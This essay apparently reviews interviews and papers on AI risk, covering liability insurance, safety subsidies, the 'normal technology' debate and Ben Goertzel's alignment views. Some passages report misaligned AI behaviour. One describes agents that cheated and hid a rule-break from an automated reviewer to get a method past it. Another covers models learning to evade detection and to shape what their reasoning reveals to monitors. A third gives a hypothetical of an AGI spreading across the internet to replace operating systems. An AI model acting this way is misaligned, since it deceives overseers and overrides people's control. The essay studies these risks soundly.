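Insurance helps when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. So it has little reason to spend $50 million a year to remove the risk. If the law makes it insure against the full amount, the premium will be about $100 million a year, and the spending pays for itself as long as the insurer offers a discount for safety.

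Insurers set premiums from past claims, and nobody has claims data on AI takeovers. Human extinction is an even bigger problem for insurance because it would leave nobody to make or pay a claim, so an insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk. Insurance therefore works best for accidents that society survives.

Subsidies address a different problem, which is that competitors can copy safety research. Say a new testing method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $10 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $50 million, but no single company would pay to develop it. A subsidy of a little over $20 million would make it worthwhile for one of them. The government would have to pick the right research, though. It might also pay for work that companies would have done anyway, since some research that makes AI more obedient also makes it more profitable.

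With a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws. This fits the comparison with software very well, because outsiders will try things the company's own testers did not think of. It fits the comparison with agents less well, because engineers can often find and rewrite the faulty line in a program but usually have to correct an AI model with more training. If they train it against each reported misdeed, it may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to avoid getting caught, which is the other lesson Crawford describes.

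All three policies are worth having for the accidents and misuse that most people expect. None of them does much about an AI system that can defeat its makers at the first attempt, so they address the risks raised by the software comparison much better than those raised by the species comparison.

Crawford has since developed his general philosophy in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book forthcoming from MIT Press. According to the Foresight Institute, he argues in it that people have more control over their lives than ever before. He also wants them to aim to control the climate, with a "thermostat for the Earth", instead of only trying to stop it from changing. If human control is the measure of progress, a misaligned AI that took control away from people would be a step backwards, however much wealth it produced.

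He has also kept talking to people who disagree with him. In November 2025 he joined speakers from the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at *AI Triad*, a public discussion held by the Berkman Klein Center. The announcement divided the debate into accelerationists, safetyists and sceptics. Judging by the line-up, Crawford seems to have been there as the accelerationist, though his essays from 2022 and 2023 don't fit that label well.

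### Whether AI is a normal technology

The chapter on how AI differs from other technologies starts at 1:13:24 and lasts two and a half minutes. That is short, given how much of Crawford's case depends on the question. Asilomar and air travel are useful precedents only if AI is similar enough to biotechnology and aircraft.

In 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the best-known argument that AI is like earlier technologies, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which corresponds to the last of Crawford's four lenses.

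The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses. Three are that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The other three are that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it, that they can set aside "speculative" risks as a category, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. A person could accept that advanced AI will spread slowly and still reject the other five.

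In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* (29 April 2026), Docker returned to the question with Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and head of policy at the AI Policy Network. They discussed benchmark trends, delays in adoption, unemployment and productivity, and spent about fifteen minutes on what Anthropic's AI model Mythos means for security.

The published notes give Wildeford's conclusion but not the reasoning, though cyberattacks seem to me the hardest case for the normal-technology view. Hospitals and law firms adopt new tools slowly because they have to retrain staff, change procedures and satisfy regulators, none of which a criminal with a capable model has to do. Slow adoption on average therefore delays many of AI's benefits while offering much less protection against the people who adopt it fastest.

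Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer an answer to part of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want other defences as well as alignment. They think the most neglected defence is society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They argue that many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. FLI's campaigns come close to that description. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both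 the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how trials could become faster. This is very close to Crawford's solutionism.

Wildeford and Kapoor's group disagree less than the episode's title suggests. Both take AI's potential seriously and pay attention to delays in adoption. They disagree about whether a technology as important as electricity should be called normal, and whether AI could remove the obstacles itself, above all by automating AI research.

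Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test that possibility. They think there is a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones, and in their first evaluations expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. AI's recent mathematical discoveries do not refute their view, because a computer can check a proof. But the evaluations covered only the agents of 2026, and the group plans to repeat them as models improve. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, human researchers will no longer hold back AI progress as they do now. Clinical trials would still take years unless someone changed how they work.

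## Ben Goertzel, May 2025: whether advanced AI can be aligned

Ben Goertzel expects human-level AI around 2029 and is trying to build it himself, but he rejects the view that it will probably kill everyone. He has a doctorate in mathematics, helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" with a 2005 book of that title, and runs SingularityNET, which develops AI for computer networks that no single company owns. Around 2008 he was director of research at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky developed much of the AI-risk argument.

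The Future of Life Institute released Docker's interview with him, *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, on 23 May 2025. Unlike Hanson, Goertzel accepts that AGI may come soon. His optimism depends on four claims:

1. The first AGI will combine several kinds of AI, and will not simply be a larger language model.
2. An AI can absorb human values by working with people, much as children do.
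3. An AGI with good values will keep them and improve itself carefully.
4. If the right people build the first AGI, it can help to make later systems safe.

### Whether the first AGI will be simple

Docker expected people to build the first AGI in the easiest way, probably by scaling up one simple method (35:53 in the recording). Goertzel replied that inventions usually start out messy. He said the first proof of a theorem is often ugly, and someone finds an elegant one 50 years later.

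He added that very simple designs for AGI already exist on paper. Before each action, such a system would search all programs up to a certain size and run the one that leads to the best result. But there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so even at 100 bits the search would cover about 10³⁰ candidates. Goertzel thinks much of the complexity of modern AI comes from working around limits on computing power.

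His own system, Hyperon, combines language models with logical reasoning, long-term memory and algorithms that imitate evolution. On 1 October 2025, Goertzel published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In it, he writes that his team wants this design to produce a system capable of self-understanding and moral reflection. He thinks this is more likely to turn out well than training a system to predict text or maximise a company's profit.

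Docker's question therefore matters for alignment too, because if scaling up language models is the easiest route to AGI, a large company will probably get there first, and Hyperon's merits won't help. Goertzel told Docker that language models were bad at complex original thinking, a claim that is hard to maintain now that AI has found the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026. His case on architecture is better. In Liron Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate that Play Podcasts dates to 19 May 2026, he pointed out that AI systems for mathematics and programming already combine a language model with software that checks proofs or runs code. But the language model is still at the centre of those systems, and he had told Docker that this arrangement would fall short of AGI.

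### Raising an AI

When Docker asked whether it makes sense to align AI with human values (48:49), Goertzel answered that people aren't aligned with themselves. He gives money to poor people he meets in Africa, but at home near Seattle he buys musical equipment with money that could feed starving children. He said people also disagree with each other. He likes the villagers he meets in rural Ethiopia, but many believe that gay people go to hell, and his mother is gay.

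Docker suggested a narrower goal that most people could accept, which was that AI should not cause human extinction or take complete control of humanity (52:41). Goertzel objected that even short rules depend on assumptions nobody has written down. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots ordered to protect people from harm take away people's tools and drug anyone who is sad. People might also disagree about whether brain implants or genetically engineered cells would mean the end of humanity.

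This is a good argument against relying on a list of rules, but it doesn't show that Docker's target is too vague to be useful. People can disagree about brain implants and still agree that an AI must not release a lethal virus. Goertzel also never addressed the half of Docker's proposal about control, and Docker did not return to it.

Goertzel thinks rules work only on top of values that an AI has already absorbed. He told Docker that repeating principles to his five children, or rewarding and punishing them, does not work very well. Doing things together that express the parents' values, and stating the principles afterwards, works better. He would raise an AI the same way.

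Goertzel would also let an AI's goals change. He argued that an AI with permanently fixed goals would find ways around them, as humans got around evolution's "goal" of reproduction by inventing birth control. He would give the AI the goal of revising its goals slowly and in close contact with people. He wants its values and human values to have high "mutual information" as both change (1:00:53).

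Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left once you know *Y*. Suppose people are equally likely to approve or reject any proposal, and an AI always takes the opposite side. You can then infer their verdict exactly from the AI's, so the mutual information is one bit, the highest possible value. High mutual information is therefore compatible with complete opposition. Goertzel used "mutual information" loosely and also wants the AI to be compassionate, but alignment then depends mostly on the compassion.

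Docker moved on to benchmarks without asking how anyone would check that an AI had become compassionate. Shapira raised the related problem in 2026 that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion comes from upbringing and how much is built in. Goertzel accepted that the capacity is built in, and said developers would have to design an equivalent for AI. He considers this no harder than other major engineering projects, and expects raising money for it to be more difficult. But parents have never had to design a child's capacity for compassion, so their success is little evidence of how hard it would be to design one for AI.

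### Random minds and counting arguments

Goertzel had made much of this case in a 2010 essay on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but thought its critics had given no clear argument that this was likely. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies republished the essay.

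Goertzel reconstructed his opponents' argument. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with a roughly human version of them could soon drift away from them. AI might also improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, and unless someone had proved it safe beforehand, the result would probably be fatal. In his essay, Goertzel called the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but disputed the others. He thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because nobody can state "safety" as a precise mathematical goal.

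By 2025, Goertzel's main response to the argument about random minds was that nobody will choose an AI's mind at random, because developers start from human culture and train systems to serve at least some people. He told Shapira that a random child might not love him, but that his own children are not random.

He also criticizes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Goertzel grants that this may be true in theory but thinks intelligence and compassion tend to go together in practice, noting that mammals tend to be more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. However, mammals also raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion instead. Goertzel is unsure how far the link between intelligence and compassion holds. He told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that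 an AGI with bad values would become kind as it grew more intelligent.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher known for work at the open research group EleutherAI, rejects this kind of reasoning at an earlier step. Belrose made the objection on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk; FLI's catalogue does not seem to include an interview with Belrose. The counting argument is that far more possible goals would lead an AI to deceive or harm people than to help them, so training will probably produce a harmful one. Belrose thinks this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The rule is unsound because its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, indifference about length gives a one-in-two chance that a cube's side is under 1 cm. Indifference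 about volume, which ranges up to 8 cm³, gives one in eight for the same cubes. Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in a 2024 essay that far more functions fit a network's training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. This shows that training strongly favours some outcomes and that counting them is a poor guide, but it does not show that training favours the goals developers want.

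### How fast an AGI would improve itself

Goertzel expects superintelligence one to three years after AGI. Docker asked whether a shortage of materials and chips would slow this down (1:15:23). Goertzel said no, because an AGI could first rewrite its own software, which now runs on many awkward layers that people built for their own convenience. He thought the AGI's own caution would slow it down most. It might make a small change, see how it works and undo it if necessary, much as he would be careful about rewriting his own brain.

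That brake works only if the AGI already has good values, so it offers little protection if alignment fails. Goertzel himself said that if the United States and China each have an AGI, neither will want to go slowly while the other goes fast. An AGI might even race to improve itself because it loves its creators and believes that the rival's creators want to kill them (1:21:43), in which case the affection Goertzel wants to instil would make the race worse.

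Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, because it could simulate the effects of each change before making it. He had no such argument for an AGI only slightly above human level, which can't predict itself as well.

Small errors matter a great deal at that stage. To use invented figures, if each change has a 99% chance of preserving an AGI's values, the chance that they are intact after 100 independent changes is only 37%. If each change has a 99.99% chance, it is 99%. Goertzel hopes that a well-designed system would correct small errors instead of accumulating them. But he thinks he has shown this only for systems much more capable than the first AGI, and he considers the period between AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous.

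### What the first AGI should do

At the end of the interview, Docker asked what to do about a race that Goertzel considered dangerous (1:23:09). Goertzel's best hope is that a group that doesn't want to control AGI builds it first and makes it open and decentralised. That AGI would plan a safe path for everyone else, and people would have to choose to follow it.

Part of the plan would be software mathematically proven to be secure. Max Tegmark of FLI and Steve Omohundro have proposed building such infrastructure already. Goertzel likes the idea but thinks it takes too many resources for now. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but he said it slows programs by a factor of several hundred. He hopes the first AGI will reduce those demands enough for governments to adopt secure software, perhaps under a treaty like those on biological weapons.

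He also mentioned a "science fictional" alternative in which the AGI spreads across the internet and replaces everyone's operating system with a secure one. He did not recommend this, but said nobody could rule it out. An AI that replaced people's operating systems without asking would come close to the complete control Docker had wanted to forbid half an hour earlier. Docker did not mention the similarity, and the interview ended soon afterwards.

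Goertzel's plan also requires the right group to win. SingularityNET is building the kind of decentralised network he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the plan. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research, he said yes, because he thinks his group will get there first anyway. He was more cautious at the end of his interview with Docker, where he called humanity's path high-risk and high-reward. He said he felt very optimistic, partly for spiritual reasons, but saw "tremendous uncertainty" when he looked at it analytically.

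### The evidence of 2026

Goertzel wrote in 2025 that people can influence language models through training, which hints that AI can learn values. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides much stronger evidence of that influence. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one chip and using the scores to choose what to try next.

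The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would score 50%, because it closed half the gap to a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, even on benchmarks the agents had not been working towards. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. In an early test on a much stronger system, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, whose scores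 on the same ten failures came close to those of the released model.

These results support Goertzel's view that alignment is partly an ordinary engineering problem. But the agents used conventional training, with none of the shared upbringing he recommends, and they could improve only what a benchmark measured. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some of them, an agent had hidden that it broke a rule to get its method past an automated reviewer.

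Developers also need to catch failures that no benchmark covers, and this is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) states that alignment is not solved. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI found that recent models solve more hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

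Mills (2026) observed in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that both trends can continue together. Suppose one model misbehaves in ten of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches nine of the ten. Its successor misbehaves in only five, but the monitor catches three, so twice as many failures get past it. Developers would also find it harder to know that the true number of failures had fallen to five.

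Goertzel's approach might make oversight easier, because his experimental agent OmegaClaw keeps a symbolic record of what it did and why. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw sometimes misunderstood its users or disabled itself while rewriting its code, so his team now has it test changes on a copy first. It did not yet have the compassionate goal system he considers essential, but he planned to add it by the end of the summer of 2026.
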